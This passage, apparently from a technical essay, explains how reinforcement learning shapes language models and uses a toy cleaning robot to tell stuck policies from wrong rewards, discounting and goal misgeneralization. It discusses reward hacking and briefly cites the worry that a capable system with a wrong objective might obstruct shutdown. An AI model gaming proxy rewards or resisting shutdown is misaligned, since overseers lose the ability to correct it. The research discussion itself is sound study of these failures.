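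On the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those. In a sample of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' abilities came from their base models and were limited by them. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every k.

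Pass@k can give credit for lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted a problem as solved only if at least one answer had both the right result and correct reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning, with some manual checks.

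Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only results can improve reasoning. If correct reasoning leads to the right result more often than flawed reasoning, it has a higher average advantage, so GRPO makes it more likely. The proof assumes that each group of answers contains both right and wrong results, so it does not apply to problems where every answer fails.

Lucky answers probably do not explain the whole difference. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems. The two findings are compatible, though, because a problem can have one sound solution among many lucky ones.

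Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a different reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 competition problems and tested it on 976 others, of which the base model had failed 265 in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of those 265 at least once. After all 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve, so it solved fewer problems in total than the base model.

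Many of the gains could be due to chance. If the model's chance of solving a problem had not changed and it solved the problem once in two rounds of 256 attempts, that success would fall in the second round half of the time. Five successes would all fall in the second round only about 3 per cent of the time. Three of the 38 gained problems had at least five correct answers at the end of training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five before training. This run therefore gives much stronger evidence for lost solutions than for new ones.

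Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining. Once a model has solved a problem in one of eight training attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already close to 1. Further training on that problem can make success more reliable, but the model can already solve it, and the training concentrates probability on the solutions that were already most likely. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on the two intermediate tests rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

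Small models studied later in 2026 still showed mostly sharpening. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before brief training and right afterwards. The base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that training a model with about a billion parameters raised pass@1 from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9. They interpret this as sharpening because the base model could already solve nearly every problem. The rise in pass@256 also shows that training does not always reduce coverage.

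*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical work arguing that language models cannot discover entirely original solutions. Models have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so today's AI is not bound by the limits of the small models from 2025. How much reinforcement learning contributed to those successes is unclear, because pretraining and large numbers of attempts may also have helped.

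### Getting a signal from problems the model always fails

Several methods make such problems learnable, and most have a counterpart in the corridor house. One is partial credit. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wrote puzzles in a programming language they invented, so that no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and training it with ordinary GRPO made no progress.

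They then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed. The model improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one complete solution in 10,000 attempts. They then took a model trained this way and went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved less than 1 per cent of the puzzles, then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent.

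This resembles rewarding the robot for each corridor cell it reaches and later removing that reward, so that it cannot settle for collecting it. The experiment is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it previously always failed. However, in the tests of generalization, performance remained poor on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach. Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 method that uses prolonged training, and credit it with helping a model solve more of the kinds of puzzles its base model did poorly on.

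Another method changes where the model starts. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the opening of a reference solution and lets it write the rest. The training program adjusts the length of the opening so that the model succeeds often enough to learn, and the model gets no opening in the final test. For the robot, this would mean starting some episodes in cell 3.

Cai and colleagues instead used demonstrations. In each of three rounds, a teacher model wrote solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what the student could solve in 256 attempts. The student learned from these solutions, then continued with GRPO. Across five models and three mathematics tests, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher supplied some of the new reasoning, like an owner steering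 the robot to room B, so this is not evidence that the student would have discovered that reasoning alone.

A group of answers that all fail can also provide a signal without outside help. GRPO loses this signal because it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the advantage with a fixed score of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. When every answer fails, the update makes all of them less likely, which shifts probability to answers the model has not tried. On average, this raises the chance that at least one answer in a group succeeds.

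When Chen and colleagues used such negative scores to train a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. Their final method also gives some weight to problems with a few successes. On 30 competition problems from 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a difference of three problems, while standard GRPO lowered it to 46.7. On two larger tests, it only kept pass@256 at about the base model's level. Each result came from a single training run. Negative scores steer the model away from wrong answers but not towards a correct one, so progress may still be slow if nearly all the untried answers are wrong too.

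### When the answers become alike

Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's answers more similar. Researchers track this with entropy, the measure of randomness behind the bonus for cooperating agents described earlier. For one token, it is

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of token a. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. Researchers usually report the average over all tokens in the answers.

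Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training and that performance levelled off as it ran out. Across 11 models, entropy had fallen by 73 per cent after 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and the models had already made 76 per cent of their eventual gains. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between entropy H and test performance R with

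R = −a·eᴴ + b

where a and b are constants for a given model and training set. When entropy reaches zero, performance can rise no further than b − a. Constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1 per cent.

Performance and entropy both change as training proceeds, so a good fit does not prove that one limits the other. Experiments that control entropy are better evidence. Cui and colleagues limited how much training could update the tokens that contributed most to the loss of entropy, which were typically high-probability tokens in successful answers. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running this method, the better of its two versions raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model. In *On Entropy Control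 in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), GRPO's test score levelled off after about 175 steps, just as its entropy ran out, while a version that kept entropy stable continued to improve.

But a model can improve without losing entropy. When Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) held entropy near its initial level in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, accuracy on a mathematics competition still rose and eventually passed that of the model whose entropy collapsed. The correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to +0.63 on a test of following instructions. Low entropy alone is therefore a poor sign of trouble. *Long-MDR* (2026) intervenes only when entropy keeps falling and reward has also stopped rising.

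Adding randomness after training does not fully restore the lost solutions. Yue and colleagues made a trained model choose its tokens more randomly, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Random token choices can change an answer's wording without changing its method, just as random turns rarely take the robot to another room.

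### Rewarding unusual answers

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty by how the model represents an answer internally. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state. They average these lists over the answer and compress the result to a vector h of 512 numbers. The novelty of a new answer, compared with earlier answers h₁, h₂ and so on, is

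novelty(h) = hᵀM⁻¹h, where M = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + h₂h₂ᵀ + …

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. Suppose each answer's vector had only two numbers, λ were 1, and three earlier answers all had the vector (1, 0). Another answer with that vector would have a novelty of 1/4, while one with the vector (0, 1) would have a novelty of 1.

In the first experiments, Tuyls and colleagues left the model unchanged. They sampled a large pool of answers, repeatedly picked the most novel one, and checked only the answers they picked. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this made checking more than 50 per cent more efficient than picking at random from the same pool on four tests of mathematics and programming. The advantage was largest on the hardest problems.

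The method helped stronger models most and sometimes made weaker ones worse. It also failed when the model sampled very randomly, possibly because incoherent answers looked novel, much like the robot's noisy television problem. The model must still write the whole pool first, so the method reduces the number of checks but not the computation. It is most useful where checking is expensive, as with proteins. It reduced the average number of checks needed to find a plausible protein from 240.3 to 6.7, though these checks used software predictions instead of laboratory tests.

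Tuyls and colleagues then added the novelty score to the reward during GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model. On the 2024 competition problems, this model did as well with 80 attempts as the ordinary GRPO model did with 256. With many attempts per problem, the ordinary GRPO model did worse than the base model on all three mathematics tests, while the model trained with the bonus matched or exceeded the base model. Its answers were also less likely under the base model, so the training did more than favour the base model's usual answers, though an unlikely answer doesn't necessarily contain a new idea.

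The bonus can provide a signal even when every answer is wrong, because some wrong answers are more novel than others. That signal favours unusual answers rather than correct ones. The bonus compares answers only within the current batch, so unlike the robot's visit-count bonus, it does not fade as training continues, but it also does not account for answers from earlier batches.

### Where the comparison with the robot breaks down

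Unlike an untrained robot, which has no reason to expect anything at the end of the corridor, a base model has learned from a vast range of text, including many worked solutions. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, the base model could solve about two thirds of the olympiad-level problems within 256 attempts before any reinforcement learning. They argue that pretraining makes reinforcement learning possible despite the enormous number of texts a model could write, but also keeps the model close to its usual answers, because most texts far from them are nonsense.

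Under the simple reward described here, a language model also loses no reward by starting an unfamiliar proof, whereas the robot loses reward on a short trip into the corridor. An abandoned proof earns 0, the same as any other wrong answer. For a single problem, raising the probability of a correct answer always raises the average reward, so the model may be on a plateau, but it is not at a local maximum.

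True local maxima can still arise because a model uses the same parameters for every problem. A change that improves performance on one problem may worsen it on others, much as a robot with a single probability for the whole house cannot change that probability in cell 3 alone.

Because a language model uses shared parameters across problems, practice on easier ones can also help it solve harder ones. If that practice raised the success rate for each step of the ten-step solution from 0.5 to 0.8, the whole solution would succeed about once in nine attempts instead of once in 1,024. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* proposes that models come to solve previously unsolvable problems in this way. In the corridor house, by contrast, getting better at cleaning room A does not bring the robot any closer to room B.

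A fall in pass@k also differs from the robot's failure because it doesn't necessarily reduce the reward. If a model knows two correct methods and stops using one, its training reward stays the same as long as the other always works.

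## Telling a stuck policy from a wrong reward, a short horizon or a wrongly learned goal

Five robots work in the corridor house with three cells. Each starts in room A, cleans it, finishes, and earns its owner a return of 10 where 46 is possible. Different faults cause this identical behaviour.

| Robot | What is wrong | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck robot | Training settled on a local optimum | Experience of going on from the far end of the corridor |
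| Wrong-reward robot | Its reward leaves out the 50 for finishing the house | A reward for room B |
| Discounting robot | Its discount factor is 0.5, so room B comes too late to count for much | A higher discount factor |
| Wrong-goal robot | It learned "clean this room" in houses where no other room was dirty | Training in houses where other rooms are dirty too |
| Short-map robot | Its map ends at cell 2, and its controller always turns back on unmapped floor | A longer map |

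For the wrong-reward robot, the trip to room B earns −4, so staying is the best it can do. The discounting robot has a complete map and computes its policy by dynamic programming, so its calculations are correct. In training, the wrong-goal robot drove along many corridors on the way back to its charger and earned the highest possible return in every house. The short-map robot always turns back before room B, so staying is the best policy in its policy class.

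Only the stuck robot could represent a policy that would have scored higher in training on the measure its designer gave it.

### When the discount makes staying right

With a discount factor γ, the trip to room B is worth

−1 − γ − γ² + 49γ³

because the robot pays 1 for each of the first three steps and gains 49 on the fourth. Cleaning room A is worth 10 at once, whatever γ is.

| Discount factor | Staying in room A | Going to room B |
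|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 8.6 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 14.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 33.0 |

The two are equal at γ ≈ 0.626. Below that, staying in room A is optimal, and no amount of exploration would change the robot's behaviour. The threshold depends on the house and rises to about 0.88 with nine corridor cells. If a designer chose γ = 0.8 after tests in the short corridor, the robot's optimal policy in the long one would be to ignore room B.

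The owner can tell the discounting robot from the stuck one by carrying it to cell 1. From there, going on is worth −1 − γ + 49γ² and turning back is worth −1 + 10γ. At γ = 0.5 these are 10.75 and 4, so the discounting robot drives on to room B, while the stuck robot turns back.

Going on from cell 1 is the better choice whenever γ is above 11/49, or about 0.22. The house therefore has three ranges of discount factor, each with a different best policy: turn back at cell 1 and stay in room A (below 0.22), go on from cell 1 but stay in room A (0.22 to 0.63), and go on everywhere (above 0.63). *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the general result that the discount factors of a finite problem always divide into finitely many such ranges. The lower end of the last range is the Blackwell discount factor. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted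 MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite problem has one, so a designer can always remove this fault by choosing γ close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the problem, so a designer who doesn't know the house won't know what value is high enough.

### A reward that leaves out a room

The wrong-reward robot has a proxy reward that differs from what its owner wants. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues use a cleaning robot to ask when such a difference does harm. Their robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward lists one number for each room, in that order, and the return is the sum of the numbers for the rooms the robot cleans. The owner cares about all three rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1].

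| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies π and π′ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable. It ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, and the owner has the opposite preference. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable, because it never ranks one combination of rooms above another that the owner likes better.

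An unhackable proxy can still leave a room uncleaned. The proxy [1, 1, 0] gives nothing for the kitchen, so a robot that cleans only the attic and bedroom already gets the highest possible proxy return, 2, while the owner gets 2 out of 3. If both rewards also subtracted 0.1 for the effort of cleaning each room, skipping the kitchen would raise the proxy return from 1.7 to 1.8 but lower the owner's return from 2.7 to 1.8, so the pair would be hackable.

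The guarantee also fails when robots can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing gets 0.5 under both the proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward. One that always cleans the kitchen gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank the robots in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot may use any action probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

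In the corridor house, the wrong-reward robot's proxy gives a return of 10 for staying and −4 for the full trip, while the true reward gives 10 for staying and 46 for the trip. The stuck robot's reward ranks the two correctly. An engineer with access to the training code could therefore tell the robots apart by computing both returns under each robot's reward, without running either robot. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often converges to suboptimal policies, so one robot can have both faults, and correcting its reward would then fix only one.

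### The right reward and the wrong goal

The robot that learned the wrong goal also had a correct reward, but in its training houses, "clean this room" and "clean the house" never required different behavior. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

The standard demonstration of a wrongly learned goal uses the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent started at the left of each level, dodged enemies and obstacles, and earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring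 the coin. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to find the wall. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

That agent was not stuck, because it had reached nearly every coin in training, and even a very different policy would not have earned much more reward there. The stuck robot, by contrast, fails in the house where it trained.

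Later experiments show that the distinction between the two is not always clear. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents on sets of levels in which the intended goal and a proxy goal differed in only a small share. In one maze game, a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese, which was nearly always in the top left corner. Agents with standard training kept heading for the corner unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was similar in a second game and about 1 per cent in a third.

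Their first theorem shows why a few informative levels may not be enough. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the levels distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal, a policy that always pursues the proxy has an average return at most α below the optimum, so training that stops within α of the optimum may stop at that policy. Suppose that one in a hundred of the wrong-goal robot's training houses had been the corridor house, and that the robot earned the maximum of 10 in the others. Its average return would be 10, and the best possible average would be 10.36. Like the stuck robot, it would then have an optimality gap in training, but its designer could easily miss a gap this small.

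Their remedy trains the agent on the levels where its regret is largest, meaning those where its return falls furthest below the best possible. Their second theorem guarantees that a policy whose worst regret is within ε of the lowest achievable also comes within ε of the best return on any mixture of the same levels. In the experiments, this training usually produced the intended goal at shares where standard training failed, such as when 1 per cent of the cheese-maze levels had the cheese away from the corner.

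But the method requires the best possible return. In the more practical version, Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced it with the highest return the agent had ever achieved on the level, so the method can fail to correct a wrong goal because the agent is stuck. For a robot that has never reached room B, the estimated regret is 10 − 10 = 0, when the true figure is 36. Something similar happened in their most complex game, where agents rarely achieved high returns by chance. One of the regret-based methods did worse than standard training there when it estimated the maximum this way, but not when it had the exact maximum.

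Retraining may not fully remove the old goal either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, then trained 96 of them again, in most cases with a different object. They tested every agent in 276 new settings with two objects each. A simple score for each object predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to fit the scores. So the agents' preferences were fairly consistent, even where training had never constrained them. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, including preferences for features the second object lacked. A wrong-goal robot that learned to clean the whole corridor house might therefore go back to cleaning one room in a different house.

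Researchers can now build such failures deliberately. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on those questions but fell from 0.40 to 0 on questions labelled B, which were identical apart from the label.

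The mathematics behind the design shows that this model was not stuck. If the model is a mixture of fixed policies with weights wᵢ, and policy i earns an average reward rᵢ on the training tasks, the average return is

J = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

The gradient then moves weight towards the policies with the highest training reward, and the weight on all others shrinks to zero. Barzdukas and colleagues prove this for softmax weights when every policy starts with some weight. Training finds the best mixture for questions labelled A, and the failure appears only on questions that training did not include.

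### Failures of capability and failures of objective

If a trained system does badly in a new situation, either its capabilities have failed or it is using them for the wrong purpose. In *2-D Robustness*, a short note on systems that learn to pursue objectives of their own, Mikulik (2019) proposed treating how well a system's capabilities hold up in new situations and how well its objective holds up as two separate dimensions. Mikulik considered a failure of the objective more dangerous in general, because a capable system with the wrong objective might obstruct people who try to shut it down. More robust capabilities are therefore not always an improvement, and it would be better if some systems became confused in new situations.

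The difference also affects which fixes make sense. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Making that model more accurate would probably reduce capability failures. But if the agent has learned a biased idea of reward, a more accurate model could help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

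Langosco and colleagues compared how well two explanations fit a path on a 20-by-20 grid. Either the path came from an agent heading for some goal, or it came from a device with fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. The probability of the first explanation was 0.9999 for a policy that always went to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and wandered at random elsewhere.

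The stuck robot does not fit neatly on either axis, because both concern new situations and it fails in a familiar one. Its objective is right, so its failure looks more like one of capability, yet nothing prevents it from driving to room B. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of the intended task. Their provisional test of capability is whether further tuning can teach the model to do the task well quickly, compared with learning from scratch. In one of their examples of goal misgeneralization, an agent that follows another player around a course keeps following when that player goes the wrong way, even though the agent loses points. When its view is turned upside down, the same agent gets stuck in one place, which they classify as a failure of capability.

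By this test, whether the stuck robot counts as capable depends on how it is tuned. If it learns values, one demonstration is enough to teach it the trip. Under gradient ascent from room A, an untrained robot that chooses evenly would learn the trip, and the stuck robot starts from a worse position than that.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate "cannot" from "does not" with a score:

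goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (best return with the agent's capabilities − random return)

One study estimated language models' capabilities from their performance on subtasks. For example, models had to build a tall tower from blocks, and a separate test showed how accurately they could measure a block when that was the only task. Most of the models, all from early 2025 or earlier, did not fully use their abilities. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task.

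In the corridor house, a robot that chooses at random earns 10.875 on average. If a separate driving test shows that the stuck robot can cross the corridor, its best possible return is 46 and its score is (10 − 10.875)/(46 − 10.875), or about −0.02. The short-map robot cannot earn more than 10, and random choices within its limits earn 8.25 on average, so its score is (10 − 8.25)/(10 − 8.25) = 1. The score therefore separates the stuck robot from the short-map robot, but not from the wrong-reward, discounting and wrong-goal robots, which also score −0.02 because they can cross the corridor but don't.

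The consistency of a robot's errors doesn't identify their cause either. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide a model's errors into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes between attempts. They found that errors become more inconsistent as models reason for longer, and they associate errors dominated by bias with consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. All five robots make the same error every time, so their errors are pure bias, even though the stuck robot's objective is right.

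### What behaviour alone can show

An observer who doesn't know how a robot works might try to infer its goal from what it does. Inverse reinforcement learning automates this inference, usually on the assumption that the agent acts optimally or nearly so. Suppose the observer knows everything about the stuck robot's reward except b, the reward for finishing the house. The trip would return b − 4 and staying returns 10. Because the robot stays, an observer who assumes it is acting optimally will conclude that b is at most 14, when the true value is 50. Watching more episodes would not correct this error, because the robot does the same thing in each.

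If an observer assumes the stuck robot's policy is optimal, the robot seems to care almost only about room A. If the observer also allows for discounting, b could be 50 with any γ below 0.63. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses both problems in general. Several rewards typically fit the same policy, and a wrong assumption about how the agent chooses its actions can lead the observer to infer a wrong reward.

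Inferring a reward from behavior is even harder without the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward R together with a planner p, which turns rewards into policies. The observer sees only the policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Their one-line proof chooses the planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.

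The stuck robot's behaviour therefore fits all of these descriptions.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 50 for finishing the house, 10 for room A | Local search that stopped too early |
| 1 for whatever the robot does in each place, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | Follows a fixed habit |
| −1 for whatever the robot does in each place, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

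The first description is true, and the others are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. They argue that preferring the simplest description favours the degenerate ones, because these need little more than a copy of the policy, while a realistic account of an agent's biases takes longer to write down. Watching the robot in more places would not help either, because their argument already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about rewards or planners that cannot come from observation.

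Even an agent that plans perfectly can be hard to predict. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent makes the best decision according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. In the paper's example of a medical system that chooses treatments, two internal models match all the training data but favour different treatments for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Observers can sometimes rule out certain decisions in advance, but here they can't rule out either treatment.

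### What experiments add

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, replies to Armstrong and Mindermann that observers usually have more evidence than a record of behaviour. The theorem shows that separating goals from competence takes additional assumptions, but people constantly recognise when others fail through incompetence rather than bad intent. Researchers can also run experiments on AI systems, such as training a model a little further or changing its instructions. Chan adds that many robots plan by local search and do badly when the search is too hard, and that calling this a failure of capability is more natural than saying the robot wanted the bad result.

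The reply doesn't refute the theorem, because a determined sceptic could include the robot's way of learning in the planner and construct new degenerate descriptions that also fit the experiments. But for a trained robot, much of the planner is known. Its designers wrote the learning algorithm, the reward and the discount factor, so they can identify the wrong-reward and discounting robots immediately by looking these up. The inference problem remains serious for the wrong-goal robot, because the goal it learned isn't written anywhere in its code.

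Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about assumptions in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. An experimenter who designs the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything in each new environment and maximises reward perfectly there. They doubt that language model agents meet these conditions, but their tests show that a small change to the environment can still be informative. A language model had to reach a square on a grid that also contained a key. When there was no door for the key to open, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards the key. The researchers also trained separate programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map showing the model's position and the goal.

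William_S, a commenter on Mikulik's note, suggested a way to measure a system's capability in new situations. Researchers would use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from the system's behaviour there, then count the training steps a new system needs to do equally well on that reward. Needing many steps would indicate that the original system was competently pursuing something, whether or not its designers wanted it.

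This would work well for the CoinRun agent. The inferred reward would be for moving right, and a new agent would need long training to dodge the enemies as skilfully. The measure would be of little use in the corridor house, because all five robots behave identically. The inferred reward would be the same for each, and a new robot would learn almost at once to clean room A and stop. The first step, inferring the reward, also depends on an assumption about the planner, the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

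Intervening on the robot is more informative. The table gives the expected results of five changes. After each change, the robot trains in the corridor house for another 5,000 episodes, starting in room A unless the table lists a different starting room, and is then tested from room A. The discounting robot recalculates its policy from its map. The others learn values, replay their trips in reverse order, and take a random action 10 per cent of the time. Those random actions would take them from room A to room B only about once in 160,000 episodes.

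| Change | Stuck | Wrong reward | Discounting | Wrong goal | Short map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer it to room B once | Goes to room B | Stays | Stays | Probably goes | Stays |
| Set the discount factor to 1 | Stays | Stays | Goes to room B | Stays | Stays |
| Start training episodes in room A and all three cells | Goes to room B | Stays | Stays, but goes on from the corridor | Probably goes | Stays |
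| Extend the map to the whole house | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays, now stuck |
| Add room B to the reward | Stays | Stays, now stuck | Stays | Stays | Stays |

A longer map or a corrected reward makes a better policy available, but the robot still has the habit of staying in room A, so it needs the same help as the stuck robot. An owner who made only one of these changes and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the original map or reward was fine. The stuck and wrong-goal robots respond the same way to every change in the table, so the owner has to check their training records. The wrong-goal robot earned all the reward available in its old houses, while the stuck robot missed 36 units of reward in every episode.

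## How to detect a policy that is stuck

An owner must notice that the robot gets less reward than it could before looking for the cause. The usual training record, a curve of average return over time, does not show this.

A robot that goes on with the same probability p everywhere settles in room A if it starts at p = 0.25, but learns to clean room B if it starts at p = 0.35. Both learning curves rise and then flatten, so someone who sees only one of them and doesn't know that 46 is possible cannot tell a stuck robot from a finished one. A flat curve may not even mean that learning has ended. In Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the language model improved suddenly after a long flat stretch.

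*Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) describes a developer who trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart and asked on the programming site Stack Overflow why its reward stayed low. The program had no exploration step, so the agent always took the action its network rated highest. The paper's tool, DRLinter, searches a program's code for such faults without running it. It found 75 per cent of the faults in 21 faulty programs and raised no false alarms.

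Reading the code can show that exploration is missing, but not that it is too weak. In the answer the developer accepted, the robot acts at random with probability 2^(−n/30) in episode n. With that schedule, a robot with a habit of turning back in a nine-cell corridor would have about a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching room B during training.

### Where the robot has been

The easiest test is to count visits to each room. After 10,000 episodes, the stuck robot has made 10,000 decisions in room A and none elsewhere. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) recommends plotting these counts as a heat map and looking for dark areas that might contain reward.

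A dark area on the map is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the policy is stuck. If the corridor had 40 cells, the map would look the same, and staying in room A would be the best policy. A policy can also be stuck when the map has no dark areas. At p = 0.1, the robot enters every corridor cell now and then, but further training still takes it back to room A.

The owner also needs to know which places the robot could have visited, and a robot that builds its own map can supply part of that list. *PLGRIM* (Kim, Bouman et al., 2021) describes an exploration system for caves and other large unknown spaces that marks "frontiers", free areas that the robot can reach but has not yet covered. A robot that continues until no frontiers remain is guaranteed to cover all the space it can reach. If the cleaning robot finishes its job while its map still shows a frontier at the door of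 room A, the owner knows where to look. But a closed door leaves no frontier, so the room behind it would be missing from the list. The system also drops places whose route looks too risky, so a robot that is too cautious about a rug could remove the corridor from the list.

Steier turns coverage into a pass or fail decision for a policy learned from stored data. The procedure gives each stored decision a weight w, which is how often the new policy would make that decision divided by how often it occurs in the data. The effective sample size is then

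(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Steier suggests requiring an effective sample size of at least 200, along with limits on two other measures. In Steier's example, 5,000 random episodes on a 10-by-10 grid have an effective sample size of only 74 for the new policy. Adding 200 episodes aimed at the poorly covered areas raises it to 312.

The stuck robot would pass this check. Its policy makes the same decisions that are recorded in its data, so every weight is 1 and all 5,000 episodes count in full. The check tests whether the data support the policy being evaluated, and they strongly support staying in room A. A policy that drives to room B would fail because the data contain no decisions from the corridor.

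Software can also check for repetition during training. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, treat repeated actions and repeated sequences of states as possible signs of a local optimum. In a test on 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, their tool warned correctly of real faults in 83 per cent of cases. With its help, 15 practitioners found 3.6 times as many faults as they did by hand. However, those figures cover many kinds of fault, not only local optima, and repetition doesn't always mean that a policy is stuck. A robot that has learned to drive straight to room B does the same thing in every episode, just as the stuck robot does. It also repeats one action four times within each episode, so it would trigger more warnings than the stuck robot.

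### Comparing the robot with other behaviour

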